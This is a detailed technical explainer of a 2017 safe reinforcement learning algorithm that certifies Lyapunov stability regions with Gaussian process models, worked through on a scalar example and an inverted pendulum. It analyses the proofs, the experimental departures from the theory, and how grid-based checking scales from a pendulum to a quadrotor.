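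New data can move the predicted mean, so a later interval may extend beyond an earlier one. For example, the interval at some state-action pair might go from 0.10–0.20 to 0.14–0.22. Since all the intervals hold simultaneously, the true value lies in both, and the algorithm keeps their intersection, 0.14–0.20. Let U_n(x, u) and ℓ_n(x, u) be the upper and lower ends of this intersection after n rounds. U_n never increases and ℓ_n never decreases, so safe pairs stay safe, as the exploration proof requires.

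### The grid condition and its constant

Theorem 2 of the paper combines this interval with the grid argument from the previous section. Let every state be within τ of a grid point. If

U_n(x, π(x)) < v(x) − L_Δv τ

at every grid point x in V(c), then with probability at least 1 − δ the decrease condition holds throughout V(c), and V(c) is a region of attraction for the true system under π. The constant is

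L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v

It comes from Lemma 1 in the appendix, which compares the predicted change of v at a grid point z, v(μ(z, π(z))) − v(z), with the true change at a nearby state x, v(f(x, π(x))) − v(x). The program can compute the first but needs the second, so the proof gets from one expression to the other by changing one part at a time.

It first replaces the model with the true dynamics at the grid point. This changes the next state by at most βσ, so v changes by at most L_v βσ. U_n already includes this term, and refining the grid does not reduce it.

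The next step is to move from z to x, using the true dynamics throughout. The state changes by at most τ. Because the policy depends on the state, the action changes by at most L_π τ. The input to f therefore changes by at most (1 + L_π)τ, the next state by at most L_f (1 + L_π)τ, and v at the next state by at most L_v L_f (1 + L_π)τ.

What remains is the present value of v, which differs between z and x by at most L_v τ. Adding the last two amounts and dividing by τ gives L_Δv. The example has these values with τ = 0.01:

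| Source of error | Bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Model error at the grid point | L_v βσ | 2 × 0.02 = 0.0400 |
| Next state changes between z and x | L_v L_f (L_π + 1) τ | 2 × 1.2 × 1.7 × 0.01 = 0.0408 |
| Present state changes between z and x | L_v τ | 2 × 0.01 = 0.0200 |

So L_Δv = 4.08 + 2 = 6.08, and the grid margin is 0.0608. Under the policy −0.7x, v falls by 0.75x² each step. With an exact model, a grid point passes if 0.75x² > 0.0608, or |x| > 0.285. With βσ = 0.02, the fall must exceed 0.1008, so only points with |x| > 0.367 pass.

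The composed constant for the same closed-loop system was 3 in the previous section, about half as large, because that calculation started from x(t+1) = 0.5x, where the policy has already cancelled most of the drift. Lemma 1 bounds the dynamics and the policy separately, so it does not account for this cancellation. Its bound allows the next state to change 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04 times as fast as the present one, when the true factor is 0.5.

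The program can avoid some of this loss because h and π are both known. It can compute how fast h(x, π(x)) changes, which is 0.3 in the example, and use the cruder product only for the unknown part, where the product is 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.34. The sum is 0.64 instead of 2.04, which lowers L_Δv to 3.28. With an exact model, the test then passes for |x| above 0.21.

Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), repeats the theorem with ordinary straight-line distance and the same formula for L_Δv. But the thesis defines L_f as the constant of the closed-loop system, which already includes the factor L_π + 1. Applying the formula as written therefore includes this factor twice and gives 8.94 in the example. This is still safe, but it makes the margin almost 50% larger for no benefit.

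The edge of the level set is a more serious problem. Theorem 2 requires tests only at the grid points inside V(c) and, unlike the 2016 rule, has no spare margin for states near the edge whose nearest grid point lies outside. The program therefore has to test every cell that the level set touches.

### Choosing the policy

For a fixed policy, the program would test one action per grid state. To choose a policy, it must also find which other actions pass the test. Berkenkamp and colleagues define D_n as the set of all pairs of a grid state x and an action u for which U_n(x, u) < v(x) − L_Δv τ.

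In the example with βσ = 0.02, the predicted next state from x = 0.51 is 0.612 + u. The pair passes if (0.612 + u)² is below 0.260 − 0.101 = 0.159, so u must be between about −1.01 and −0.21. The current policy's action, −0.357, is well inside this range. At x = 0.35 the range is narrower, from −0.57 to −0.27, and the current policy's action fails because −0.245 is outside it.

A policy is acceptable on a level set if, at every grid state in it, the policy's action is in D_n. The algorithm searches over all policies with Lipschitz constant L_π and all levels c, and takes the acceptable combination with the largest c as π_n and c_n. It follows directly from Theorem 2 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, V(c_n) lies inside the true region of attraction of π_n in every round (Theorem 3).

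The limit on L_π restricts which policies the search can find. The policy must output zero at the equilibrium, so with L_π = 0.7 its action at x = 0.35 can't exceed 0.245 in magnitude, and no permitted policy reaches the passing range. Setting L_π = 1 permits the policy −x. It also raises L_Δv to 6.8, which makes the test stricter at every grid point, but the stronger policy outweighs this, and the test now passes for |x| above 0.335 instead of 0.367. In other systems, allowing steeper policies could just as well shrink the region where the test passes.

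For machines with limits on their state, Berkenkamp also requires the search to keep c below c_max, the smallest value of v outside the permitted region. The level set then lies inside the permitted region, and since the system never leaves the level set, it never breaks the limits. If the example system must stay between −0.9 and 0.9, c has to be below 0.81.

Near the equilibrium, this search is not enough on its own. In the example with L_π = 0.7, no action passes at grid states with |x| below 0.317, not even one that moves the system to zero in a single step, because v is already smaller there than the required decrease. The algorithm therefore counts the initial policy's state-action pairs as passed from the start. These pairs form the set S₀, which contains each grid state in the initial safe set together with the action that π₀ takes there. Before collecting any data, the algorithm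 sets the upper bound for these pairs to v(x) − L_Δv τ.

Close to the equilibrium this number is negative. Since v is never negative, the entry can't be a true bound on v and is better read as a label for pairs already known to be safe. The initial safe set therefore has to cover the gap. No other actions pass in the innermost part of the gap, so the new policy has to keep the old policy's actions there. Strictly, it should also keep them between the grid points, because a label provides no margin for those states.

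### Why nobody can solve this search exactly

Berkenkamp and colleagues call the search for π_n and c_n intractable in general. They don't explain why in detail, but the form of the problem suggests some reasons. The search is over functions from states to actions, and the chosen function has to satisfy one condition per grid state. These conditions are linked, because actions at neighbouring states may differ by at most L_π times the distance between the states. Increasing c adds more grid states, and therefore more conditions.

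With a single action variable, this would still be manageable if the passing actions at every grid state formed one unbroken range. For a given c, finding suitable actions would then be a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently relative to the number of grid points, though that number may be enormous. But the passing actions may form separate ranges. If the action enters the dynamics as u², for example, a strong push in either direction may pass when a weak one fails. The algorithm then has to choose a range at each state, and a choice that suits one state can make the conditions impossible to satisfy at the next. With two ranges at each of 100 grid states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. For a neural network policy, the conditions depend on thousands of weights in a complicated way, and gradient descent may end at a policy that isn't the best.

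The search as stated also has no criterion for performance. It maximises the certified region, so it would select a sluggish policy over a quick one whose region is slightly smaller. The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues ran first optimises the policy approximately and then computes the certified level set for the result. If the new level set is smaller, the program can go back to the previous policy.

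### Choosing an experiment

The policy has to make v fall, but an experiment only has to end somewhere from which the policy can recover. The set of safe experiments S_n is therefore more permissive about actions than D_n. In its simplest form it contains the pairs (x, u) for which x is in V(c_n) and

U_n(x, u) ≤ c_n

This condition ensures that the next state is still in V(c_n), from where π_n brings the system back to the equilibrium.

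Suppose the certified level set in the example runs from −0.8 to 0.8, so c = 0.64. At x = 0.51, the learner may try any action between about −1.39 and 0.16, whereas the policy is limited to actions between −1.01 and −0.21. The learner could try u = 0.1, which pushes the system outwards to 0.712 and almost doubles v. Trying this once is harmless because the system stays inside the level set, but using it as a permanent policy would drive the system out.

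The algorithm picks the safe pair with the widest interval, U_n − ℓ_n, which is where the model's prediction of v is least certain. It then drives the system to that state, applies the action, records the next state and updates the model.

As in the 2016 method, the theory assumes that the learner can reach the chosen state, but safety does not depend on reaching it. The learner may steer in any way, as long as it switches to π_n whenever the next action would have U_n(x, u) > c_n.

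For the proof about exploration, the paper replaces D_n and S_n with more cautious versions. The actions are now on a grid too, and the algorithm uses confidence intervals only at pairs where it could already experiment safely in the previous round. It extends the results to other pairs by Lipschitz continuity. Suppose (x, u) is an old safe pair at distance d from a new pair. The new pair enters D_n if

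U_n(x, u) − v(x) + L_Δv d < −L_Δv τ

and it enters S_n if its state is in V(c_n) and U_n(x, u) + L_v L_f d ≤ c_n. (S_n has the smaller constant because an experiment involves no comparison with the present value of v, and because the distance d already includes the change of action.) These rules make it possible to say exactly how knowledge spreads from one pair to the next, but they also spread it more slowly than the statistical model would.

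### What the algorithm promises

Theorem 4 guarantees three things, jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. The certified set V(c_n) is always inside the true region of attraction of π_n. Every experiment in S_n leads to a state inside that region, so no experiment makes the system fail. After finitely many experiments, the learner has found at least everything a certain oracle would have found.

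The oracle is an imaginary learner with the same starting set S₀, Lipschitz constants and grid as the algorithm. It is given v(f(x, u)) to within an error ε at every pair (x, u) it can safely try, and it always finds the best permitted policy. It certifies the largest level set it can, adds the pairs that have become safe to try, and repeats until nothing changes. The resulting set is R_ε. By the theorem, S_n eventually contains R_ε and never goes beyond R₀, the set for an oracle with no error.

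Berkenkamp and colleagues call this "full exploration" and describe the result as the largest region that an algorithm with the same knowledge could safely find for the given v. The size of that region depends heavily on what the oracle is assumed to know. In the example with τ = 0.01, neighbouring grid states are 0.02 apart, so certifying a new state from its neighbour requires v to fall by at least 6.08 × 0.02 = 0.12 on top of the ordinary margin of 0.06, or 0.18 in total. Suppose the initial safe set runs from −0.4 to 0.4. The outermost grid state is 0.39, where v is only 0.152. Even an action that brings the system to zero in one step makes v fall by only 0.152, which is less than the 0.18 needed. The oracle therefore never certifies a new state, and the algorithm meets the definition of full exploration without enlarging the initial safe set.

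On a grid ten times as fine, the same step needs a fall of about 0.018, and the initial policy already achieves 0.119 near the edge, so the safe set can grow. The simpler rule for D_n, which uses the confidence interval at each new state directly, would not get stuck even on the coarse grid. With a linear Gaussian process prior on g, a few measurements near zero are enough to predict 0.2x quite well everywhere, and with an exact model every grid state beyond 0.285 passes. People would want to use this simpler rule, and it has the safety guarantee, but there is no proof that it explores because the full-exploration theorem covers only the cautious rule.

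### Why the number of experiments depends on the grid

The proof of the third statement proceeds in steps. Since the intervals never widen, the safe set S_n never shrinks. Suppose it stays the same for a while. The learner keeps measuring wherever the interval is widest, and each such measurement provides information about g. The total information that n experiments could provide is limited by the information capacity γ_n, so the measured intervals can't all remain wide. If the set has been unchanged since round n₀, the appendix shows that the widest interval is at most

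L_v √(C q β_n² γ_n / (n − n₀))

where q is the number of state variables and C = 8/log(1 + s⁻²) depends on the noise level s. After enough experiments this is below ε. The learner then knows as much about the safe pairs as the oracle does, so if the oracle could add another pair, the learner adds one too.

Each batch of experiments therefore either adds at least one pair to the safe set or shows that exploration is complete. The safe set can't contain more pairs than R₀, which limits the number of batches. The required number of experiments n* is the smallest one for which

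n* / (β² γ) ≥ C q L_v² (|R₀| + 1) / ε²

with β and γ taken at n*, and |R₀| being the number of grid state-action pairs in R₀.

In the main text of the paper, L_v² is in the denominator on the right-hand side, which would mean that a steeper Lyapunov function needs less data. The appendix has it in the numerator, which is correct because a steeper v turns the same error in the predicted state into a larger error in v. Doubling L_v while keeping ε fixed therefore makes the right-hand side four times as large. The thesis has the same discrepancy between the theorem and its proof.

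|R₀| counts state-action pairs, so it depends on both the state grid and the action grid. The pendulum has two state variables and one torque, so halving the spacing of both grids multiplies the number of pairs in a given region by eight. The bound on the number of experiments grows by at least the same factor. A finer grid may also increase |R₀| by letting the oracle reach further, as it does in the example.

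For the example system, with illustrative values of L_v = 2, ε = 0.05, a noise level of 0.1 and β²γ = 5, one batch takes about 14,000 experiments. With 1,000 states and 1,000 actions, the finer grid has up to a million state-action pairs, so the bound may reach 14 billion experiments. It would be even larger if β²γ grew with the data, as it does in the theorem.

The bound should be far larger than any real learner needs, because the proof assumes that every batch adds only one pair, whereas one measurement often narrows the intervals at many pairs at once. The bound is useful as a proof that exploration eventually ends, but not for planning how long to run the machine.

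Even finiteness requires the left-hand side to grow without limit as n increases. Because β² grows roughly in proportion to γ, γ has to grow more slowly than the square root of n, so the sublinear growth that Berkenkamp and colleagues mention isn't quite enough. Two kernels for which Berkenkamp states growth rates meet this condition on a fixed region. For the linear kernel, γ grows like the logarithm of n, and for the squared exponential (Gaussian) kernel it grows like a power of that logarithm.

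### Which guarantees need a Gaussian process

The safety guarantees require only a calibrated model and the Lipschitz assumptions. Theorems 2 and 3 don't depend on the intervals coming from a Gaussian process. Neither do the proofs that experiments are safe and that S_n stays within R₀, although Theorem 4 states these results under the Gaussian process assumptions. An ensemble of neural networks could therefore replace the Gaussian process without changing the safety proofs, if someone could show that its error bars hold at every state and action simultaneously. That condition is demanding, and neural networks don't usually come with such a proof.

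Only the claim that the learner catches up with the oracle needs more, because calibration does not imply that intervals shrink as data arrive. The abstract of Berkenkamp and colleagues makes the same division: it derives stability certificates from statistical models in general, and adds the Gaussian process for the result on collecting data. The additional assumption is the bound B_g on the norm of g, as in the 2016 paper, with a differentiable kernel. Under this bound the model is calibrated with

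β_n = B_g + 4s √(γ_n + 1 + ln(1/δ))

which is usually far smaller than the 2016 multiplier. Together with the information capacity, it also gives the rate at which the intervals shrink.

The scalar example shows why that rate matters. Suppose an engineer knows that the model's prediction is never off by more than 0.02, but the model does not improve with data. This error bound is perfectly calibrated, so every certificate and every experiment is safe. But the intervals stay equally wide however many experiments the learner performs, so under the policy −0.7x the test keeps failing at every grid state with |x| below 0.367.

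## The inverted pendulum experiment and what it guaranteed

Apart from a one-dimensional illustration, Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their algorithm on one system, a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. The Gaussian process predicted the motion over one time interval. Its prior model was a linear approximation of the true dynamics that used too low a mass and left out friction.

A controller designed for a lighter pendulum pushes too weakly, so it may let the real one fall even if it easily holds the lighter one. *safe learning* (2017), the code library that accompanies the paper, contains a related example. The true pendulum there has a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of 0.5 metres, while the model assumes 0.1 kilograms and 0.4 metres. Near the upright position, gravity pulls the rod over with about 0.74 newton metres per radian of lean, but the model predicts only 0.39.

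The initial policy was optimal for this wrong model and stabilised the pendulum only in a small region. The learner replaced it with a neural network that had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With two inputs and one output, the network has 1,120 weights, not counting biases. The cost function was a weighted sum of the squared state variables and the squared torque.

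After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown well beyond the initial safe set and still lay inside the true region of attraction of the new policy. Control was much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning. This shows that the loop can start from a poor model and improve on it safely. The experiment doesn't show how good the final controller is by other standards, because Berkenkamp and colleagues compared it only with the initial policy, built on the wrong model.

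### A value function as the Lyapunov function

The theory assumes that someone supplies v. In the experiment, v was the value function J, which gives the total future cost of starting in a state and following the policy. Reinforcement learning programs often compute such a function anyway, so using it as v takes little extra computation.

Berkenkamp and colleagues argue that a value function is a Lyapunov function if every state except the equilibrium has a positive cost. Without discounting, the total cost from x is the cost r of the present step plus the total cost from the next state:

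v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(f(x, π(x)))

The paper concludes from this that v(x) ≤ v(f(x, π(x))), but this inequality is backwards and would mean that v never falls. Since r is positive away from the equilibrium, v(x) > v(f(x, π(x))) there. With this correction, the argument works wherever the total cost is finite, and v falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step.

But the experiment used a discount factor γ below 1, which makes a cost count for less the later it occurs. If x′ is the next state, the equation becomes J(x) = r + γJ(x′). Solving for J(x′) and subtracting J(x) gives

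J(x′) − J(x) = ((1 − γ)J(x) − r) / γ

So J decreases only where the cost of the current step is greater than (1 − γ)J. Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 1 now, 10 at the next step, and nothing after that because it has reached the equilibrium. Without discounting, the values of J are 11, 10 and 0, which decrease as required. With γ = 0.8, the first value is 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, so J rises from 9 to 10 even though the policy reaches the equilibrium. The condition fails in the first state because 1 is less than 0.2 × 9 = 1.8.

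Discounting can also give an ordinary-looking value function to a policy that doesn't stabilise the system. For example, the closed loop x(t+1) = 1.02x(t) drifts away from zero. With cost x², its undiscounted cost is infinite, but with γ = 0.95 it is about 86x². This function is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, but it rises by 4% at every step.

A discount factor closer to 1 makes the condition easier to meet, but a low one encourages a well-behaved value function, according to the notes in *safe learning*'s example with a cart-pole, a pendulum hinged on a moving cart. The notes also say that a high discount factor encourages a larger region of attraction. This makes sense, since with γ = 0.8 the penalty for a fall 20 steps ahead is discounted to about 1% of its full value, so training does little to make the policy prevent it.

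J might also not fall on the real pendulum because the program computes J from the model's mean prediction, which may be wrong, and because it only approximates J between a finite number of states.

None of this invalidates the certificate, because the grid test of Theorem 2 compares v before and after a step, regardless of how v was obtained. If v rises at a grid state, that state fails and the level set must exclude it. In the drifting example, every state the program tests would fail. A bad value function therefore produces a small certified region rather than a false one, provided that v is continuous and positive away from the equilibrium and the program uses correct Lipschitz constants.

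A value function also depends on the policy, so recomputing it after each policy update changes v. Theorem 2 still applies to each policy with its own v. But a level of 0.5 describes different sets under the old and new v, and the new region need not contain the old one. The exploration proof, in which safe sets only grow, relies on a fixed v.

### Training the policy

The practical algorithm trains the network by gradient descent before it computes the certified level set. The training minimises this sum over all grid states x:

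r(x, π(x)) + γJ(μ(x, π(x))) + λ(U(x, π(x)) − v(x) + L_Δv τ)

The first two terms estimate the long-term cost. The bracket is negative exactly when x passes the grid test, so it pushes the policy towards actions that make v fall even in the worst case. It also discourages steep policies, because L_Δv grows with the Lipschitz constant of the network.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set λ to 1, so the bracket is a penalty and doesn't force any state to pass. If the bracket is −0.05 at one grid state and +0.03 at another, they sum to −0.02, and the surplus at the first state offsets the failure at the second. The separate check afterwards catches the failure.

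With this approach, the exploration guarantee no longer applies, because it requires the best permitted policy in every round. The program also tries only actions within a fixed distance of the current policy's action. Berkenkamp and colleagues reason that gradient descent changes the policy only a little at a time, so measurements of very different actions would rarely help enlarge the region.

### How the run departs from the safety theorem

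Berkenkamp and colleagues write that the practical algorithm retains the safety guarantees. This is true if the confidence multiplier β is valid, but in the experiment they fixed β at 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They acknowledge that this gives a high-probability decrease condition for each state separately, not for all states jointly.

The difference matters because v has to fall throughout the level set. If the upper bound held with probability 97.7% at each of 100 states and the errors were independent, all 100 bounds would hold with a probability of only about 10%. A Gaussian process treats errors at neighbouring states as strongly correlated, so the real figure is probably much higher, but the paper doesn't estimate it. The successful run is evidence that β = 2 was adequate for this pendulum, but it doesn't certify stability with a known probability of failure.

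They also used local Lipschitz constants of v instead of one global constant, which made exploration much faster. In their view this doesn't affect the guarantees, which is true if each local constant bounds the slope of v wherever the proof needs it. For the change in the present value of v, the constant must bound the slope over the whole cell around the grid point. The related pendulum example in *safe learning* uses only the slope at a single point. If v = x² and the cell around the grid point 0.50 extends to 0.51, the slope is 1.00 at the grid point but 1.02 at 0.51. The error is small and shrinks as the grid gets finer, but the result is strictly an approximation, not a bound.

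The library also departs from the theory, less visibly, in how it treats states around the upright position. The theory exempts the initial policy's state-action pairs there from the grid test, but the library takes a list of initially safe states and keeps them marked as safe after an update. If a newly trained network acts differently from the initial policy in those states, nobody has shown that it stabilises them.

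The network must also output zero torque at the upright position, or that position is no longer an equilibrium. The cart-pole example ensures this by leaving out the biases, so a zero input gives a zero output. For the rest of the inner region, one could repeat the local analysis of Bobiti and Lazar for each new policy. Without such a step, there is no proof that the pendulum comes to rest.

### Where the algorithm needs the grid

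The practical algorithm uses a grid to test the decrease condition at every grid state in the level set, to sum the training loss over the grid states, and to store the value function J on a triangulation. The triangulation divides the plane of angle and angular velocity into triangles. The program keeps one value of J for each corner and interpolates linearly inside the triangles. It finds these values by solving one equation per corner, which sets J there equal to the immediate cost plus γ times the interpolated value at the predicted next state.

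The triangulation makes one of the theory's conditions easy to check. A piecewise-linear function has its local minima at vertices, so searching from vertex to vertex can find any extra minimum of v.

The second and third jobs don't really need a grid. The cart-pole example in the paper's own code, *safe learning*, has four state variables and trains on random batches of 100 states instead of a grid, with a second neural network for the value function. But this example has no Lyapunov certificate. It estimates the region of attraction by simulating up to 2,000 steps from states on two planes through the four-dimensional space.

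The description of the pendulum experiment gives neither the number of grid points nor the running time. The related pendulum example has a fixed policy and also uses β = 2. Its uniform grid has 3,001 points per axis, or about nine million states. An adaptive version starts from 501 points per axis, or about 251,000 states, and refines cells where necessary. The library predicts the dynamics in batches of 10,000 states, so one pass over the uniform grid takes about 900 batches.

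The *inverted pendulum* example in the older code for fixed policies includes a warning that it runs very slowly, mainly because of the repeated Gaussian process predictions, and a note that a less conservative Lipschitz constant would allow a coarser grid. Since the margin is L times τ, halving L allows twice the spacing, and the pendulum's grid then needs a quarter as many points.

### Objections from the reviewers

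Three anonymous reviewers assessed the paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Two called the experiment a toy problem, and the third wanted a more challenging one. One recommended rejection, mainly because the paper did not properly explain how it related to existing work. The other two were favourable, although one doubted that the algorithm, exactly as presented, would be very useful in applications.

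This reviewer also noticed that the experiment uses the same function for cost and risk, which makes it hard to describe tasks where the most rewarding states are right next to dangerous ones. One example is a racing car that should take a bend as fast as it can without leaving the track. The objection applies only to the choice v = J, because the theorems allow any suitable v. But the theorems require the system to settle at one resting state, so they wouldn't fit the racing car either.

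Another reviewer thought the paper understated the curse of dimensionality. The paper's answer was that the policy can be computed offline, but the running time could still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The published paper says plainly that checking on a grid suffers from this curse. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that policies need not be updated in real time, since a policy that has passed the check is safe to use indefinitely. For systems with more dimensions, they suggest an adaptive grid.

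The check doesn't have to run in real time, so a slow check doesn't endanger the pendulum. But the program has to make every prediction and repeat the check whenever the policy changes, so the reviewer's objection is still valid.

The reviewer who recommended rejection also objected that a learner can't just sample states and actions. To try a torque at a lean of 10 degrees and a certain speed, the learner first has to get the pendulum there, which may take several planned steps. In the practical algorithm, the program uses the backup policy to drive the system to the chosen state, but that policy moves it towards the upright position and may never pass through the chosen state. In the related example in *safe learning*, the program picks a safe state and action and evaluates the true dynamics there, with no trajectory leading up to it. A simulator can do this, but on a real pendulum someone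 would have to place the rod at the right angle and speed before every measurement.

Nine years later, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) made the same criticism in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, writing that the 2017 method relies on manual resets at each time step and on a grid for computing the safe set. Andreas Krause co-authored both papers, so the remark is unlikely to be a misunderstanding. The algorithm does need resets to collect data as described, but the certificate doesn't depend on them. A learner that explores along ordinary trajectories, with the certified policy as its backup, is just as safe. But it can measure only the states it reaches, and the proof of full exploration no longer applies.

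## How the number of grid points grows from a pendulum to a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues do not say how many grid points a machine with more state variables than the pendulum would need, but a short calculation shows that the check is easy for a pendulum, feasible for a cart-pole and infeasible for a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors).

### Counting the points

Scale each of the q state variables to run from −1 to 1, and lay a cubic grid over them with spacing h. Along each axis, a state is at most h/2 from the nearest grid point. The 2017 paper adds up the distances along all axes, so the total can reach qh/2. For this to equal τ, the spacing must be 2τ/q, which takes about q/τ points per axis. The whole grid then has about

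(q/τ)^q

points. The table applies this formula to four machines with τ = 0.01 and assumes that a computer tests a billion points per second. The figures are simple arithmetic and do not come from a published experiment.

| Machine | State variables | Grid points | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 × 10⁴ | 0.00004 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 26 seconds |
| Robot arm with three joints | 6 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 years |
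| Quadrotor | 12 | 8.9 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁰ years |

The arm has an angle and an angular velocity for each joint. The quadrotor has a position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, each described by three numbers. From four variables upwards, each additional variable multiplies the number of points by more than a thousand, so a computer a thousand times as fast could not quite handle one more variable in the same time.

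Both assumptions make the check look faster than it would be. A billion tests per second is very optimistic, because each test needs a Gaussian process prediction for every state variable. The pendulum example in the 2017 paper's code library has 3,001 points per axis, which on this scale means a τ of about 0.0007. With that τ, one check of the cart-pole would take 15 days instead of 26 seconds.

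However, the program only has to test the level set, which is smaller than the cube. A ball that just fits inside the cube fills 79% of it in two dimensions, but only 0.03% in twelve. If the quadrotor's level set were such a ball, it would contain about 3 × 10³³ grid points, and checking them would still take about 10¹⁷ years.

A better arrangement of the points does not rescue the method either. Under the 2017 paper's distance, the states within τ of a point form a diamond in two dimensions and a similar pointed shape in higher ones. The volume of this shape is (2τ)^q / q!, where q! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to q. The cube has volume 2^q. Even if the shapes filled the cube without overlapping, it would take at least

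q! / τ^q

of them to do so. For the robot arm this is 7.2 × 10¹⁴ points, or about eight days, so a clever arrangement might conceivably make that check practical. The quadrotor would still need at least 4.8 × 10³² points. Even with the ball-shaped level set as well, the check would take about five trillion years.

One could also measure distance by the largest difference in any single variable. A cubic grid then needs only (1/τ)^q points for the same τ, but the Lipschitz constant can be up to q times as large, because all q variables may change at once. To keep the same margin, τ has to be q times smaller, so the number of points is again (q/τ)^q in terms of the original τ.

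### Why the program has to cover the whole region

These counts assume that the program needs a point near every state. This assumption holds, by an adversary argument, if the program has only a Lipschitz constant L and the value of F (the change in v over one step) at the points it tests.

Suppose that F equals −m at every tested point, and that some state x is at a distance r ≥ m/L from the nearest one. A second function can be built by taking the function that is −m everywhere and adding a cone centred on x, with height Lr and slope L. The cone reaches zero at distance r, so the second function also equals −m at every tested point, and its Lipschitz constant is L. But at x it equals −m + Lr, which is zero or more, so v does not fall there. The program receives the same values from both functions, so if it certifies one, it also certifies the other. Choosing the points one at a time doesn't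 help, because every test returns −m, which gives no information about where to test next.

Every point in the region must therefore lie within m/L of a tested point. By the volume bound, this takes at least q!(L/m)^q tested points. The grid test requires Lτ < m, so it uses a radius just under m/L. Another test with the same information could use fewer points only by arranging them better.

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies a more general form of this problem. A program has to find the maximum of an unknown function f in d dimensions, with Lipschitz constant L, and prove that its answer is within ε of the true maximum. If f is constant, the first evaluation finds the maximum, but proving it takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations, because f could be more than ε higher in any region not yet sampled.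 Similarly, a controller may be stable everywhere, and a few simulations may suggest this, but proving it from point values may take too many evaluations to be feasible.

For other functions, Bachoc and colleagues showed that the best possible number of evaluations is nearly proportional to the integral of

1 / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d

over the region. For the decrease condition, f is F, its maximum is −m, and the required accuracy ε is about m, so the expression becomes 1/|F(x)|^q. The program therefore needs few points where v falls a lot and many where it barely falls. If v falls ten times as much in one part of the region as in another, the first part needs 10^q times fewer points per unit of volume. Non-uniform grids exploit this, but they cannot avoid the dense grid where the margin is thin.

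The lower bound weakens when the steepest slope of F is close to L, because the adversary can then add only a shallow bump without making the slope exceed L. The bound also assumes exact evaluations, which is reasonable for the grid test because the program evaluates a known model on a computer.

The adversary argument does not apply to programs that use the formula of the dynamics or the weights of a neural network. For example, −0.75x² is negative for every nonzero x, which is clear without testing any points. For a linear system, solving one matrix equation proves stability, even with a hundred variables. The 2017 program could use such information, since it has formulas for v, the prior model, the policy and the Gaussian process prediction. The grid test ignores these formulas, but some verifiers use them to bound an expression over a whole cell.

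### What makes τ small

In the grid test, τ can be at most the margin left after model error, divided by L. The number of points is proportional to (1/τ)^q, so halving τ multiplies the number of points by 4 for the pendulum (q = 2) and by 4,096 for the quadrotor (q = 12).

Some of this loss comes from loose constants. In the one-variable example with the policy −0.7x, the composed constant L_Δv was 6.08, about four times the steepest slope of F, which was 1.5. The same fourfold overestimate would require 16 times as many points with two variables and 17 million times as many with twelve. A neural network policy tends to make the problem worse, because its exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a conservative estimate for theirs.

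The margin can also be small because the controller acts often. Suppose a controller acts a hundred times a second and brings a single state variable 1% closer to zero at each step. With v = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, v falls by only 0.02 per step at the edge and by 0.005 at x = 0.5. But L_Δv is at least about 4, because the formula adds the change in v before the step to the change after it, although the two nearly cancel. The test then passes only if τ is below 0.005 at the edge and about 0.001 at x = 0.5. Halving the time step halves the fall in v but not L_Δv, so faster control requires a finer grid and more computation.

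Model uncertainty reduces the margin. At x = 0.4 in the earlier example, v falls by 0.12, and an uncertainty of βσ = 0.02 takes away 0.04 of that, so the allowed τ shrinks by a third. In twelve dimensions, the same relative loss would multiply the number of grid points by 130, so more data about the machine can save a lot of computation.

*Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (Zhao, He and Liu, 2022) combines these influences in an explicit rule for τ. Their program overrides a learning agent whenever its action would be unsafe. It uses a "safety index", a function that is high in dangerous states and that a safe action must lower. To verify that a safe action always exists, they check a grid of states with a Lipschitz margin, much as in the 2017 paper.

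Their rule limits τ to the square of a fraction. The numerator is the improvement that the best action can achieve in the least favourable state, and the denominator contains the Lipschitz constants and the uncertainty of the Gaussian process. The fraction is squared because their bound on this uncertainty grows with the square root of the distance from a measurement. If the available improvement halves, τ has to be four times smaller, so the grid needs 16 times as many points with two variables and 4,096 times as many with six. Here each point requires a measured transition as well as computation.

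One of the extra terms in Zhao and colleagues' grid condition contains the number of grid points multiplied by τ. With two or more state variables, that product grows as the grid gets finer, although they write that the extra terms vanish as τ goes to zero. Their procedure halves τ whenever the condition fails, which may make it fail by more. The problem probably comes from the bound, because the real uncertainty between exact measurements shrinks as they get closer together.

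### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also grids the state space, and control engineers have more experience with it and have published running times for it. The engineer specifies which states are unsafe. For every grid point, the program then computes how close the machine would come to an unsafe state with the best possible control and the worst disturbances, such as wind. It starts from each point's distance to the unsafe states and works backwards in time, updating every point until the values stop changing.

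The method doesn't need a candidate v or a policy. It finds the largest safe set and the safest action in each state, which is more than the Lyapunov check provides, but the program has to store a value for every grid point and update it many times. These values solve a partial differential equation. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the guarantees of an earlier safe learning method of this kind depend on a solution that the program only approximates. A common remedy, mentioned by Shih, Meier and Rai in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, is to count a state as safe only if its value exceeds zero by a small margin.

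The amount of computation again grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes direct use of the method intractable in most cases, according to the overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017). *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi-based Guaranteed Safety Analysis via System Decomposition* (Chen, Herbert and Tomlin, 2016) puts the practical limit at about five variables.

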